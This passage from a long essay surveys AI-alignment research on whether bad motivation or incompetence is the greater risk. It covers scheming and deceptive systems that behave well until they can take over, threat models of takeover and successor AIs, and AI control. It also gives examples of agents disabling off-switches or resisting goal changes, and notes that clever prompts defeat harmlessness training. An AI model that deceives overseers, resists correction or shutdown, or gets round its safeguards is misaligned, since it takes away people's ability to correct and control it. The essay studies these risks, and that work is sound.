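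Staged deployment needs time as well. Samuel Albanie, one of Shah's co-authors, discussed this with Filan in AXRP's *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach* (2025). DeepMind's plan assumes that AI capabilities will not jump suddenly if computing power and research effort grow gradually. It still allows for rapid progress in calendar time, since AI systems may come to do much of the research. Filan imagined new stages arriving every three days, then every day and a half, too fast for DeepMind's staff to design safeguards. Albanie agreed that AI systems would then have to do much of the safety work, and said that development would have to stop if people could not be confident enough in that arrangement.

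The argument about adversaries is therefore persuasive for systems that people test without time pressure and can withdraw one by one. It is much less persuasive when many copies work faster than people can check their output, and their developers are in a race they are unwilling to pause.

### 5. Who will build competence anyway

The second reason Shah and colleagues gave for setting mistakes aside is that many people are already working to make AI systems more capable.

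But their work may not remove the rare, severe mistakes that buyers have little reason to pay to prevent. Some abilities may also lag behind others. Christiano told Dai that if AI turned out to be comparatively bad at philosophy and long-term thinking, improving its relative ability in those areas would be one of the most promising responses.

A system that is merely incompetent usually produces a bad result sooner or later, which gives engineers something to measure and fix. A system with a hidden motive may produce good results for as long as it needs people's trust, so market pressure and ordinary testing are less likely to fix bad motives than incompetence. This supports putting extra work into motivation rather than general capabilities, though not necessarily ahead of research on preventing rare, severe mistakes, which companies may also neglect.

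Even someone who is sure that motivation is the larger problem need not want every new researcher to work on it. In 2018 Dai counted about 20 people working full-time mostly on AI motivation, and knew of none working full-time on value corruption, the danger that AI might change people's values for the worse. He thought the two risks were comparable, and suggested that even if value corruption were a tenth as large, it should have at least two researchers. Christiano did think work on value corruption was about ten times less valuable, and he agreed that a ratio of ten researchers to one was roughly right. He added that a person could call motivation more urgent and still believe that the next researcher would do more good elsewhere. Kosoy argued that even an unlikely risk can be urgent if it is grave enough and may take many years to solve.

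### Shah's view in 2025

Shah still works on misalignment, but he does not expect it to end in catastrophe. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, conducted in December 2025 and published the following June, he said no argument had persuaded him that catastrophic misalignment would happen by default. He did consider it plausible, and thought that was enough to justify a significant amount of work.

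Shah agreed that developers could easily train a system to deceive them by accident. But he expected them to train systems on tasks that last a week or a month at most, not a year. Such a system would naturally learn to seize any chance of a high score by the end of the task. Taking over the world would make sense only for a system with much longer-term goals. Shah knew of no argument that ruled out the possibility that a habit of deceiving people on short tasks might grow into such goals, but he did not think this was the most likely result.

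He also expects researchers to see many of the underlying problems in advance, such as the difficulty of supervising systems more capable than themselves, and to improve their methods by trial and error. He is not much reassured by how well current models behave, because his original worry was about superhuman systems, whose reasoning people may be unable to follow. In a passage quoted in *rohin shah on agi safety*, he says that his team usually plans between three months and five years ahead. It is not trying to solve the problem for all future systems at once. Wiblin, who interviewed him, says Shah thinks deciding which safety work to do is a smaller challenge than getting it done within the competing constraints of an AI company.

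Shah's optimism weakens the first step of Christiano's argument, that AI built with current understanding has a good chance of not trying to do what people want. It also narrows the difference between bad motivation and mistakes. He and his colleagues gave mistakes low priority because ordinary methods would probably deal with them, and he now thinks ordinary methods will probably prevent catastrophic misalignment too. But there is still an important difference, because a badly motivated system that knows it is too weak to take over may behave well until it is strong enough, while a merely mistaken system would not wait for the moment when its error could do the most damage. Developers would therefore need methods that still work the first time a badly motivated system has the power to take over.

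## Serious harm from well-motivated systems

A well-motivated system may still do a great deal of damage by mistake, even though it doesn't wait for the moment when its error would do the most harm. Dai, Kosoy and others have described how such a system could cause a catastrophe because it lacks a particular competence. Researchers who put motivation first usually answer that the system would look for its own weaknesses, ask for help and let people repair the harm. How convincing this answer is depends on which competence is missing.

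### A faulty sensor

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, and in March 2019 another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed near Addis Ababa. The crashes killed all 346 people on board the two planes. The MAX handled differently from older 737s when its nose was high, so Boeing had added a program called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to make it feel like them to pilots. If the angle between the wings and the oncoming air was too large, MCAS adjusted the tail to push the nose down.

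On both flights a sensor wrongly reported a steep angle. MCAS lowered the nose, the pilots raised it, and MCAS lowered it again. Indonesian investigators found that Boeing had made MCAS depend on only one of the plane's two sensors, and that manuals and training had given pilots no guidance about MCAS. Boeing issued instructions after the first crash, but the second plane still crashed.

In 2026 a participant in a seminar on AI alignment argued that MCAS was an aligned system that killed people. It responded as its designers intended to the data it received, but the data were wrong. MCAS was not AI in the usual sense, but engineers could have trained a neural network to do the same job. On this view, MCAS lacked a way to detect false readings.

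One objection is that the sensor was part of the system, so the system as a whole did not do what its designers intended. But an AI system could also receive bad information from the equipment around it. Another objection is that Boeing's engineers would have wanted MCAS to ignore false readings. They would have, but a system that always did what they would have wanted, whatever information it had, would never make mistakes, and Christiano's definition doesn't require that. One commenter replied that if MCAS counts as aligned, then so does a car, and everybody already accepts that cars can kill people.

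A more serious objection is that MCAS, like a car, wasn't trying to do anything. Christiano himself doubted that his definition applies to the least capable systems, and nothing in MCAS represented Boeing's wishes or the passengers' safety. An assistant who bought apples to please his employer would have a reason to go back for oranges once she corrected him, but MCAS kept lowering the nose even though the pilots corrected it repeatedly. A system that was trying to keep the plane in the air would have had reason to treat their struggle as evidence of a fault and check the other sensor. Someone who puts motivation first could therefore use the crashes as an example of what happens when a system lacks it.

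Still, even that system would have had to decide very quickly whether the sensor or the pilots were wrong, and sometimes the pilots are wrong. If it guessed wrongly, the passengers would have died despite its good intentions. The crashes resemble the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, in which the components met their requirements but the design was unsafe, so they are weak evidence about AI systems with motives. They are better evidence about correction, because the pilots were best placed to correct the program and knew that something was badly wrong, but did not have enough time.

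### Skilled plans from false beliefs

AI systems have often been far better than people at some things and far worse at others. A well-meaning system that plans brilliantly but misunderstands its own situation could carry out a sophisticated plan that is disastrous for its user. A more capable system would have more ways to check its beliefs, but Kosoy thinks that expecting this to prevent such accidents treats competence as a single scale. If it were, a weak system that means well would make silly mistakes but couldn't do much harm, and a strong one would make only mistakes that people would have made too.

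Her example is a superhuman AI system that comes to believe it is living in a simulation run by another agent. The simulation would look exactly like the real Earth at first, so nothing the system observes counts against the belief. It then concludes that the simulator will do something terrible to its user unless the system takes a certain action. It takes that action to protect the user, but it is actually in the real world. This can happen even if no simulator exists, because the system only has to reach a conclusion about what one might want.

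A system ordered to do something harmful may not need to be convinced that it is in a simulation to obey. Suppose it thinks there is a 1% chance that it is in one, and that the simulator would punish disobedience with 1,000 times as much harm as the action would do in the real world. If the action does 1 unit of harm, the expected harm from disobeying is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 units, while the expected harm from obeying is 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 units. A system that simply minimised expected harm to its user would obey. Its calculation would be correct, but it would have been mistaken to take the simulation hypothesis seriously in the first place.

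Kosoy suggests in *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* that the danger depends on what a superintelligent system knows about possible simulators. In principle, engineers could supply the competence missing in her example by giving the system an "atheist prior", a set of starting beliefs that excludes simulation hypotheses, but she warns that this might be very difficult in practice.

Shah granted that well-intentioned mistakes could take this form but did not think it likely. One reason to agree with him is that the system could ask its operator first. If it said that it believed it was in a simulation and proposed to act on this, almost anyone would say no. But the same false belief could give it a reason not to ask. It might think the operator was part of the simulation, or expect the simulator to punish it for asking. Good motivation would prevent the disaster only if the system kept consulting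 people whatever it came to believe about the world.

Many readers will dismiss the example as too strange, and nobody has a good way to estimate its probability. But the same general pattern could occur in a more familiar situation, such as a military crisis, where a system helping a government might accept a forged report of an imminent attack and plan the response very well.

### Building the next system

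A well-meaning system could also create a badly motivated one. Christiano allowed for this in his original definition. In 2023 he estimated a 15% chance that humans would build AI systems that take over, and a further 7% chance that the systems humans built would not take over but would build even smarter ones, and that a takeover would happen later. He described these figures as best guesses. Nearly a third of the takeover risk in his estimate therefore came from successors.

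Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, by Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny (2026), considers what would happen if people handed virtually all of this work to AI systems, which would develop and align their successors, deal with other dangers such as rival AI projects, and decide on strategy. Greenblatt and Stastny mostly assume that the first systems are not schemers (AIs that secretly work against people) and ask what else could go wrong.

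Quite a lot could go wrong even if AI systems are well-motivated. They would need good judgement on questions where feedback is poor or never comes, and they would need to do messy, conceptually confusing research that people can't check effectively. For example, a research system might develop a test for hidden goals and find that it works on 1,000 existing models. If the next model stored its goals in a different way, it could pass the test while having goals nobody wanted. The research would look sound, and the system that did it would have reported its findings in good faith.

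Small risks also accumulate. Suppose each generation of systems has a 95% chance of building a sound successor. The chance that ten generations all succeed is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%. But if each generation is better at the job than the last, so that the risk of failure halves each time (5%, then 2.5%, then 1.25%), the chance that all succeed never falls below about 90%, however many generations follow.

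The hope is that well-motivated systems would behave like the improving series, an idea Redwood Research calls the "Basin of Good Deference". If the first systems were aligned, wise and competent enough, they would work on making their successors more so, and early imperfections would shrink. Redwood Research is fairly confident that something like this basin exists but says it is unclear how easy it would be to get into. It estimates, with a question mark after the figure, a more than 90% chance that the systems would manage the risks if they had a good start and perhaps a month's lead over outside dangers.

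Much depends on starting with a good enough system. The suggested target is one that matches top human experts in safety research and general judgement, and that stays aligned while doing the equivalent of decades of human work. Human experts disagree strongly about what should be done, so matching them might not be enough, though Redwood Research guesses that it would be. The effort needed to stay in the basin is also unknown. It might be negligible, or it might be ten times the effort of making the systems more capable, which would be too much for a developer with a rival close behind. The systems might also be unable to estimate the effort needed, because it is hard to evaluate whether a successor is good enough.

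The post does not rank competence above motivation, and says that avoiding scheming is a large fraction of the difficulty. But if researchers had cheap and almost perfect tests of behaviour, it says, scheming would probably be fairly manageable, while producing systems fit to take over the work might still be difficult. It recommends handing the work over to systems only slightly more capable than the job requires, since weaker systems are easier to oversee and less likely to scheme. This would require developers to improve abilities that might otherwise lag, such as strategic judgement and philosophical skill.

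This is a better answer to the problem of successors than relying on good intentions, but it makes some work on competence part of the plan for safety. Greenblatt and Stastny expect commercial pressure to at least partly resolve many of the difficulties, because companies also want systems that do open-ended tasks well. It's less clear that customers would pay for good judgement about questions whose answers will be known only after several generations of AI. According to Reed's (2026) summary of an interview recorded in June, Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, thinks companies' alignment plans might work but sees no compelling evidence that they will keep working through the transition from human-level to superhuman systems.

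### Value corruption

In each of these cases, a person with enough time and information could see that something had gone wrong. Dai worries that well-meaning systems could damage the judgement people would use to notice such failures. He calls this value corruption, meaning that AI changes people's values or moral judgement in ways they would reject if they understood them.

He compares human values to machine-learning systems. Researchers can alter a photograph of a cat so slightly that no person would notice, and a program that normally recognises cats will call it something else. Such programs also tend to fail on images unlike those in their training. Dai saw no reason to think that human values lack similar weaknesses, and he described several ways in which helpful systems could expose them:

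- They could give people so much power so quickly, or put them in such unfamiliar situations, that their moral development can't keep up.
- They could create options that some part of the human mind can't resist, like stronger versions of addictive video games and social media.
- While looking for ways to improve the world, they could search through so many possibilities that they find the ones people are wrong to approve of.
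- They could produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive, perhaps because people asked for them.

The search for improvements is another case of Goodhart's law, with human approval as the measure. In all of these cases, the systems cannot tell a good change from one that people merely come to accept.

A system cannot easily avoid this problem by asking people. Dai suggested thinking of a human as a badly designed AI system whose code nobody understands and which has passed safety tests only in a very narrow range of situations. A much more powerful system could not safely ask such a person just any question. It would have to break a large decision into questions the person could handle, then infer what he would say about the whole. If it did this badly, the questions could corrupt his values.

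New technology changes people's values even without AI, and Shah pointed out that a technology for making humans smarter would raise the same problems. Dai thought AI was worse because it might speed up technical progress much more than moral and philosophical progress. If AI made technology advance ten times as fast and moral understanding twice as fast, in ten years people would face a century's worth of new powers and temptations with only 20 years' worth of learning how to handle them.

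Christiano agreed that the problem was real but preferred to say that a society's values change and that people have preferences about how they change. He thought the word "corruption" suggests an unrealistically clear line and makes people think the speaker wants values to stay fixed. Dai objected that this framing leaves out the possibility of moral facts. If there are such facts, a society could be badly wrong even if its values had developed exactly as it wished. Christiano doubted that this would make a difference to anyone building an AI system. He said that even without moral facts, a helper has made a mistake if it fails to mention something that would completely change a person's mind.

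They disagreed more about size. Their figures from 2018 are rough personal opinions.

| In a future where AI becomes solidly superhuman within 20 subjective years | Christiano | Dai |
|---|---|---|
| Badly motivated AI | Destroys perhaps 20% of the future's value | Risk above 20% |
| Value corruption by well-motivated AI | No figure for the loss; work on it about a tenth as cost-effective | Risk above 20%, comparable to bad motivation |

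Dai and Christiano were thus fairly close on bad motivation, and almost all of their disagreement was about value corruption. Dai at first took the factor of ten to mean that value corruption would reduce the future's value by only 2%. Christiano explained that he had been comparing the benefits of research, not the amounts at risk.

He doubted that research on value corruption would help much, for two reasons. First, people who cared about the problem could already protect themselves fairly well if they had aligned AI. In an extreme case, someone could think about their values in seclusion, at their own pace, while AI systems looked after their interests, and take control of their resources when ready. Second, most people don't care how their values change, so a better understanding of how to protect values would not help them much. Dai replied that this indifference gives AI designers more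 influence, and that persuading a few designers to protect people's values is easier than persuading everyone who uses AI.

Christiano also sketched a case against his own position. The argument was that human values might be so sensitive to their surroundings that the changes of a single generation could halve the value of the future, and that there might be a 50% chance that AI would speed up such changes far more than it sped up people's understanding of how to prevent them. He was not persuaded, partly because the argument required several such claims to be true at once.

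Shah thought the outcome depended mainly on the operators. If they agreed that questions about values were hard and needed solving, a well-motivated system would defer to them and help them think. If they didn't, he was very pessimistic that any system would solve the problem against their wishes, because it would have no obvious source of information about what to do and they would have no reason to use it. He concluded that the solution would have to come mostly from people, for instance through public debate and laws, and he was weakly optimistic that they would manage it.

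Dai replied that if people could coordinate so well, they could also delay AI until researchers had solved the motivation problem, so that problem wouldn't be urgent either. Shah answered that AI development was already under way, whereas people find it easier to agree on limits to things they don't have yet. But as Dai said, people once didn't have AI either.

On the technical side, Dai proposed building AI that is at least as good at helping with philosophical questions as with technical ones. A user could then ask whether a new technology was likely to corrupt him, or whether a moving argument was a good one. This seems a strong reply to Shah, since a system that did not act against its operator's wishes would still need this ability, which good motivation doesn't provide and companies may be slow to develop. Christiano had said something similar about AI's relative weakness in philosophy.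 Shah said he had not been thinking of such problems when he wrote that motivation contained the urgent part.

In 2023, Christiano gave these dangers more prominence. He estimated a 22% chance of an AI takeover and another 15% chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future in some other way during a period of rapid change, without going extinct. His examples included people driving themselves crazy and making unwise commitments. These figures don't show that he had come to agree with Dai, because the 15% covers more than value corruption and a probability doesn't measure how useful research would be.

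In 2025 Dai gave a further reason for working on neglected problems. Company leaders and governments are unlikely to release a system with a safety problem they can see and understand. Solving such a problem may therefore mainly speed up the system's release, while problems they don't understand remain. Bad motivation is becoming easier for them to see, but people may not notice a slow decline in their own moral judgement.

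### When the operator is the danger

Dai mentioned a case in which the system makes no mistake. If an AI system is aligned with Alice and she sees an advantage in manipulating Bob, its alignment won't stop her from using it to manipulate him. A more competent system would only make the manipulation more effective.

In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) examine this problem for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI superior to humans in virtually all cognitive capacities. They think misaligned AGI might disempower humanity. But if such a system could overpower everyone for its own purposes, it could also do so for those of whoever controlled it. They doubt that any human can be trusted with that much power, which would be more than anyone has ever had.

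An earlier argument held that this follows from the definition of alignment, because a completely aligned system tries to do whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung disagree. They describe alignment as a match between a system's goals and those of some group *A*. The system gives no weight to the goals of people outside *A*, so those people have no protection. But *A* could in principle include everyone whose interests matter morally, leaving nobody outside. Christiano's definition, by contrast, starts with a single operator.

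Alignment can also be static or dynamic. A system is statically aligned if its goals match the operator's now, and dynamically aligned if they continue to match when the operator's goals change. A would-be dictator needs dynamic alignment to carry out a long plan, because a system that kept its old goals might stop cooperating halfway through. But static alignment is also unsafe, since it can become misalignment as soon as people's goals change. This complicates researchers' hope of relying on correction, because a system that always lets its operator redirect it is safer when it has misunderstood a well-meaning operator but also more useful to a malicious one.

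Whether alignment research increases misuse in practice depends on the method. Developers commonly train models on ratings by humans or another AI system to be helpful, honest and harmless. Harmlessness means refusing dangerous requests. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that training for helpfulness and honesty makes a model more useful to people with bad aims, and that the harmlessness training meant to counteract this is fragile. Users can often get around it with cleverly worded prompts, and a tiny amount of further training can remove it. When Anthropic's researchers introduced constitutional AI, a method in which an AI system provides the ratings, they acknowledged that it could make harmful systems easier to train.

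How someone can misuse a model depends on their access to it. Anyone who can use it can try different prompts. Retraining it requires more access, and directly changing its internal activity requires access to its internal workings, which usually only the developer has. If a company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone with the skill and equipment can do all of this.

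Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung claim only that many current techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, and they do not measure by how much. An untrained model that ignored instructions would be less useful to a terrorist, but also to everyone else, so companies would have little reason to sell one. The choice is usually about which safeguards to add to a helpful model, rather than whether to have one.

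Those who put motivation first can say they never promised to solve this problem. Christiano defined alignment relative to an operator and left the choice of operator to others, and Shah hoped to deal with conflicts between people by means other than technical research. A developer could also train a system to refuse harmful orders from anyone. But a system that refuses its operator is, in that respect, no longer trying to do what the operator wants, at least in the ordinary sense of "wants". Somebody must also decide what the system refuses, and that person gains some of the power the refusals were meant to limit.

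Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend good governance above all, along with making systems harder for users to manipulate and using AI control methods, which limit what a system can do even if its goals are bad. These technical measures can restrain customers and thieves as long as the developer maintains them. They offer little protection against the developer's leaders, who can order staff to switch the measures off. Only other people, such as employees, courts and governments, can stop the leaders, and they would have to act before the leaders had a system powerful enough to let them ignore opposition.

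## Whether capable systems fail systematically or erratically

Most arguments on both sides are about AI systems that nobody has built. Another approach is to look at how existing systems fail, and whether this changes as they become more capable. If they tend to pursue the same wrong goal, then goals are the main worry, but if they fail erratically, reliability matters more.

How a system fails also affects how much warning people get. A steady unwanted goal might stay hidden, while erratic behaviour would be obvious throughout development, as Jascha Sohl-Dickstein pointed out in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023). He theorises that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. If so, a superintelligent AI system would be more likely to cause something like an industrial accident than to pursue a single goal at humanity's expense.

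Sohl-Dickstein ran what he described as a pilot survey of 14 scientists he knew, to test whether more intelligent entities are less coherent. Four of them listed 60 AI models, organisms, well-known people and organisations. Five people then ranked the whole list by intelligence and six others ranked it by coherence, without knowing his hypothesis. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models, the entities that ranked higher for intelligence ranked lower for coherence. But the raters disagreed widely about coherence, and a crow may seem less coherent than a sea anemone only because people understand fewer of its actions.

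### Bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper that Sohl-Dickstein co-wrote, measured the errors of AI models directly. They used a standard formula from statistics:

*error* = *bias*<sup>2</sup> + *variance*

Bias is the distance between a model's average result and the right one, and variance is how much its results scatter around that average. Suppose a man weighs 70 kg. A bathroom scale that always shows 72 has a squared error of 4, all of it from bias. A scale that shows 68 half the time and 72 the other half also has an average squared error of 4, but all of it comes from variance. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as variance divided by error, so the first scale scores 0 and the second scores 1.

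Oddly, this definition makes incoherence equal to the success rate on tasks that a model either gets right or gets wrong. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong answer as 0, a model with success rate *p* has an average result of *p*. Its squared bias is therefore (1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup>, and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*). These add up to 1 − *p*, the failure rate. Dividing the variance by this total gives an incoherence of *p*.

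| Success rate | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

A model that improves from 50% to 99% becomes almost twice as incoherent by this measure, although its answers vary far less.

The calculation exactly matches the paper's measure for programming tasks, because each test either passes or fails. It also matches the Brier score, one of the paper's measures for multiple-choice questions, when the model picks one of two options. The paper's main multiple-choice measure uses logarithms and a geometric average. If a model picks one of two options, its incoherence on that measure is about *p*/(1 − *p*) when *p* is below a half and close to 1 when *p* is above it, so it rises with accuracy even faster.

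Hägele and colleagues measure a model's incoherence on a set of questions by dividing its total variance by its total error. This equals the model's success rate only if that rate is the same for every question. A model that always solves nine questions and always fails the tenth has an incoherence of 0, while one that solves each of the ten 90% of the time has an incoherence of 0.9. Comparing the incoherence of two models with different accuracy can therefore be misleading unless one also knows how their failures are spread across the questions.

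### Longer reasoning and larger models

In the summer of 2025, the researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench) and questions about the models' attitudes to matters such as being switched off. The models usually attempted each task at least 30 times.

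Errors were more erratic on tasks where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The size of the effect varied, but it appeared in every leading model and every kind of task in the study. On SWE-bench, o3-mini was the least incoherent model when it took few actions, but its incoherence rose fastest as the number of actions increased. In one of the most variable cases, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected.

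Longer tasks are usually harder, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same task. They split each model's attempts at a GPQA question or SWE-bench repair into a shorter half and a longer half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but errors in the longer half were substantially more erratic.

The results for larger models were mixed. On easy MMLU questions, errors were less erratic in larger Qwen3 models than in smaller ones. On the hardest questions, errors tended to be more erratic in the larger models, but this trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, while the errors of Meta's Llama 3 models did not become more erratic with size on the hardest questions.

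The link between incoherence and success rate may explain part of the trend on hard questions, since that is where larger Qwen3 models improved most. It doesn't explain the results for easy questions, where larger models became more accurate but less incoherent. It doesn't explain the effect of length either. Models were less accurate on questions that took them longer, which alone should have lowered their incoherence. The two halves in the other comparison were about equally accurate.

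Hägele and colleagues also trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. Larger models got closer to the minimum, but their bias shrank faster than their variance. The researchers concluded that the models learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably. However, each model always chose its most likely next step, so the variance came from different starting points, not from repeated runs of the same task. The experiment also had only one goal to learn, and every training example showed it being pursued correctly.

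Some methods made errors less erratic, including raising the reasoning budget in a model's settings, which slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. This seems to conflict with the effect of reasoning length, but a model that spontaneously reasons for unusually long may be struggling with the question, while a larger budget may give it more chance to correct itself.

Averaging several answers from o4-mini on GPQA reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers, up to 32, but didn't change bias. For a model with a 50% success rate, averaging four answers would reduce variance from 0.25 to 0.0625 and incoherence from 0.5 to 0.2. But an agent acting in the world often can't average its actions. For example, a company can compare four draft contracts, but it can sign only one.

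### What the measurements leave out

In *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM objected that the Anthropic paper uses "incoherence" in a technical sense but draws conclusions about incoherence in the everyday sense. Someone incoherent in the everyday sense undermines his own plans. A model with very little variance and even less bias would hardly ever fail, yet it would be highly incoherent by the paper's definition. RobertM asked why anyone should expect such a model not to pursue goals contrary to his interests.

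Sohl-Dickstein replied that it would still be a much better position to be in, because any unwanted goal would probably differ between copies of the model and change over time. In the discussion of RobertM's post, a member of the paper's team conceded that the term "coherence" had caused confusion and proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence".

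Bias also need not come from bad motivation. A child who always forgets to carry the one makes the same kind of mistake in every sum, without wanting wrong answers. RobertM made this point about the small models in the valley experiment, whose bias came from a lack of ability. Variation is not always a fault either. One commenter noted that the best strategy in some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, is to choose moves at random.

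Another dispute concerns systems that behave well until they have a chance to seize power. RobertM thought the paper largely assumed away this kind of deception. Sohl-Dickstein answered that such a system would count as biased, because it would consistently bring about an outcome people did not want. That is true if researchers measure that outcome. But if they test the system only on exam questions and software repairs, and it performs as well as it can, it may show no more bias than an honest system.

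The effect of length may have nothing to do with how models pursue goals. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that many questions allow more plausible answers after a long chain of reasoning than after a short one. For example, a quick calculation might point to only one of four options, while a long derivation could plausibly end at any of them. The question itself would then make errors more scattered in long attempts. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out. If this explanation is right, capable systems may still fail erratically on long tasks, but the experiments reveal less about why.

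The paper's conclusions about superintelligent systems are its largest extrapolation from the data. Its abstract suggests that future AI systems will sometimes cause industrial accidents but are less likely to consistently pursue a misaligned goal. RobertM thought that experiments on much weaker models did not justify this. Sohl-Dickstein expects measured trends to predict the failures of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do, because trends in small AI models have often continued in much larger ones. He also apologised for the paper's blog post, which he said the team had written hastily and had since revised. He now describes the effect of length as extremely robust and the effect of intelligence as complex.

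A commenter defended the paper's relevance by comparing it with Soares's prediction that abilities will generalise further than good goals. If Soares is right, a capable system in a new situation should fail consistently, like the CoinRun agent that kept running to the right. Scattered failures would be evidence against the prediction, though the commenter was not sure how strong.

Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear right answers and believed that training had not given the models a significantly wrong objective for them. They worry that when developers specify an objective badly, the resulting bias will become the main source of error as other errors disappear. They conclude that research on reward hacking and badly specified goals becomes relatively more important. Their results therefore support prioritising reliability only over preventing systems from learning wrong goals from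 good training, and give no reason to neglect goal specification.

### Dangerous systems with untidy goals

In 2023, Sohl-Dickstein raised the possibility that a system that often works against itself could still be very dangerous if it is capable enough. He suggested that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its total ability multiplied by the fraction of that ability it applies coherently. An agent with an ability of 10 that uses 80% of it coherently has an effectiveness of 8. One with an ability of 100 that uses only 30% of it coherently has an effectiveness of 30, nearly four times as much. The raters judged humans less coherent than many animals, but humans still harm those animals.

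Inconsistent goals can also lead to consistent harm. A council might plan a school on the site of a wood one year, a car park the next and a bypass the year after, but each plan requires felling the trees. Similarly, AI systems whose final goals vary between runs might take the same dangerous steps each time, such as acquiring money or computing power or avoiding being switched off, because those steps would be useful for many different goals.

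Erratic behavior would still make some catastrophes less likely. A takeover that required thousands of copies to cooperate secretly for years would be hard for systems that behaved inconsistently. How long this protection lasts depends on training. Companies want agents that can work on long projects without losing track, and a commenter on RobertM's post argued that this requires the coherence whose growth the paper questions. Sohl-Dickstein agrees that companies are working hard to reduce errors, but says they do little to influence whether the remaining errors come from bias or variance.

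### Evidence from agents

Other studies from 2026 had AI agents repeat tasks, but they mostly measured consistency rather than goals. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) recorded 1,140 runs by six models on 19 tasks. Consistency averaged 0.87 for the agents' choice and order of tools, but only 0.69 for the details they entered into those tools. For example, an agent booking a meeting might open the same calendar each time but enter a different hour. Rabanser and colleagues, by contrast, found that the order of actions often changed as well.

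*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) examined long tasks across 11 model families and found evidence of both erratic and systematic failure. On some tasks, a model succeeded in some runs and failed in others, apparently because small random deviations gradually took it away from an approach that works. On other tasks, it failed every time, usually by taking a similar wrong path. The study attributes these consistent failures to a lack of capability.

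*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) also found many consistent mistakes. Across 8,000 runs, it found 61 combinations of a model and a hard task in which the model behaved much the same way each time. Automatic scoring marked 52 of them wrong, and about 70% of those 52 were genuine errors. The most accurate of the four models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also the most consistent, the opposite of what the hot mess theory would suggest. However, the study measured variation in all behaviour, not only in errors.

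A more decisive experiment would give many copies of an agent the same long job, with real opportunities to do something unwanted, such as giving themselves extra permissions. Researchers would need to compare failures within each run as well as between runs. Suppose 100 copies each manage a company's purchasing for a month, and five of them each start favouring a different supplier for no good reason. The failures would look scattered between runs, but each of the five copies could have pursued its own aim steadily all month. The member of the paper's team who responded to RobertM said the study did not measure this kind of consistency. One commenter thought such behaviour would be unstable, because an agent that picked its goal at random and then lost track of its work might pick another the next day. An agent that kept good notes might stick with the same goal.

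Researchers would also need to find out why each copy failed. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes two tests. Repeating the safety instruction just before the harmful step would show whether the agent had lost track of it. Giving the agent an explicit way to ask for more information would show whether it had failed to look for the danger. If it still took the harmful step, its values would be the more likely cause. The post predicts that most failures would disappear in these tests, which would mean they were failures of competence. But a reminder could also make a badly motivated agent behave well because it suspected somebody was watching, so researchers would have to check that it still behaved well after the reminders stopped.

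## Accepting correction and shutdown

Capable systems do less lasting harm if people can stop and fix them when they fail, whether they fail systematically or erratically. Christiano and Shah both expected that a system trying to help would accept correction, so many of its errors would be temporary. This disposition to let an operator correct, modify or shut down the system is called corrigibility.

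Corrigibility matters to the comparison between goals and capabilities because it would let people correct failures of either kind. If a household robot is throwing away the children's toys, its owner can switch it off without knowing whether its goal is wrong or it can't recognise a toy. Correction still depends on someone noticing in time and on the harm being reversible.

### What corrigibility requires

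The term "corrigible" comes from *Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper by Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes a definition of a corrigible system as one that "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention". An incorrigible system is like an employee who behaves badly and is crafty enough to block every attempt to sack him, through legal technicalities or by manipulating colleagues.

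The 2015 paper also set out more exact conditions for an agent with a shutdown button. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, paraphrases them:

1. The agent shuts down when somebody presses the button.
2. It does not stop people from pressing the button.
3. It does not press the button itself or cause anyone else to press it.
4. Any new agents it creates also obey shutdown commands.
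5. Otherwise, it pursues its ordinary goal.

A design can easily meet some of these conditions by giving up others. A machine that switches itself off every morning never resists shutdown, but it is useless. An agent that earns a large reward for shutting down will do so when someone presses the button, but it may also provoke people into pressing it.

### Why a fixed goal gives a reason to resist

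Stuart Russell's standard example is a robot that has to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it is switched off. Suppose the robot values delivering the coffee at 10 and expects a 20% chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. Leaving the switch alone has an expected value of 8, and disabling it has an expected value of 10, minus whatever the robot loses by disabling it. If that loss is less than 2, the robot will disable the switch, even if it has no fear of death.

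The same reasoning applies to changing the robot's goal. If someone reprograms it to fetch tea, it won't fetch the coffee. Hudson (2026) points out in *Corrigibility Transformation* that changing an agent's goal is like shutting it down and replacing it with a different agent. People may need to change an agent's goal because they specified it badly, because the agent learned the wrong goal from good training, or because they have changed their minds.

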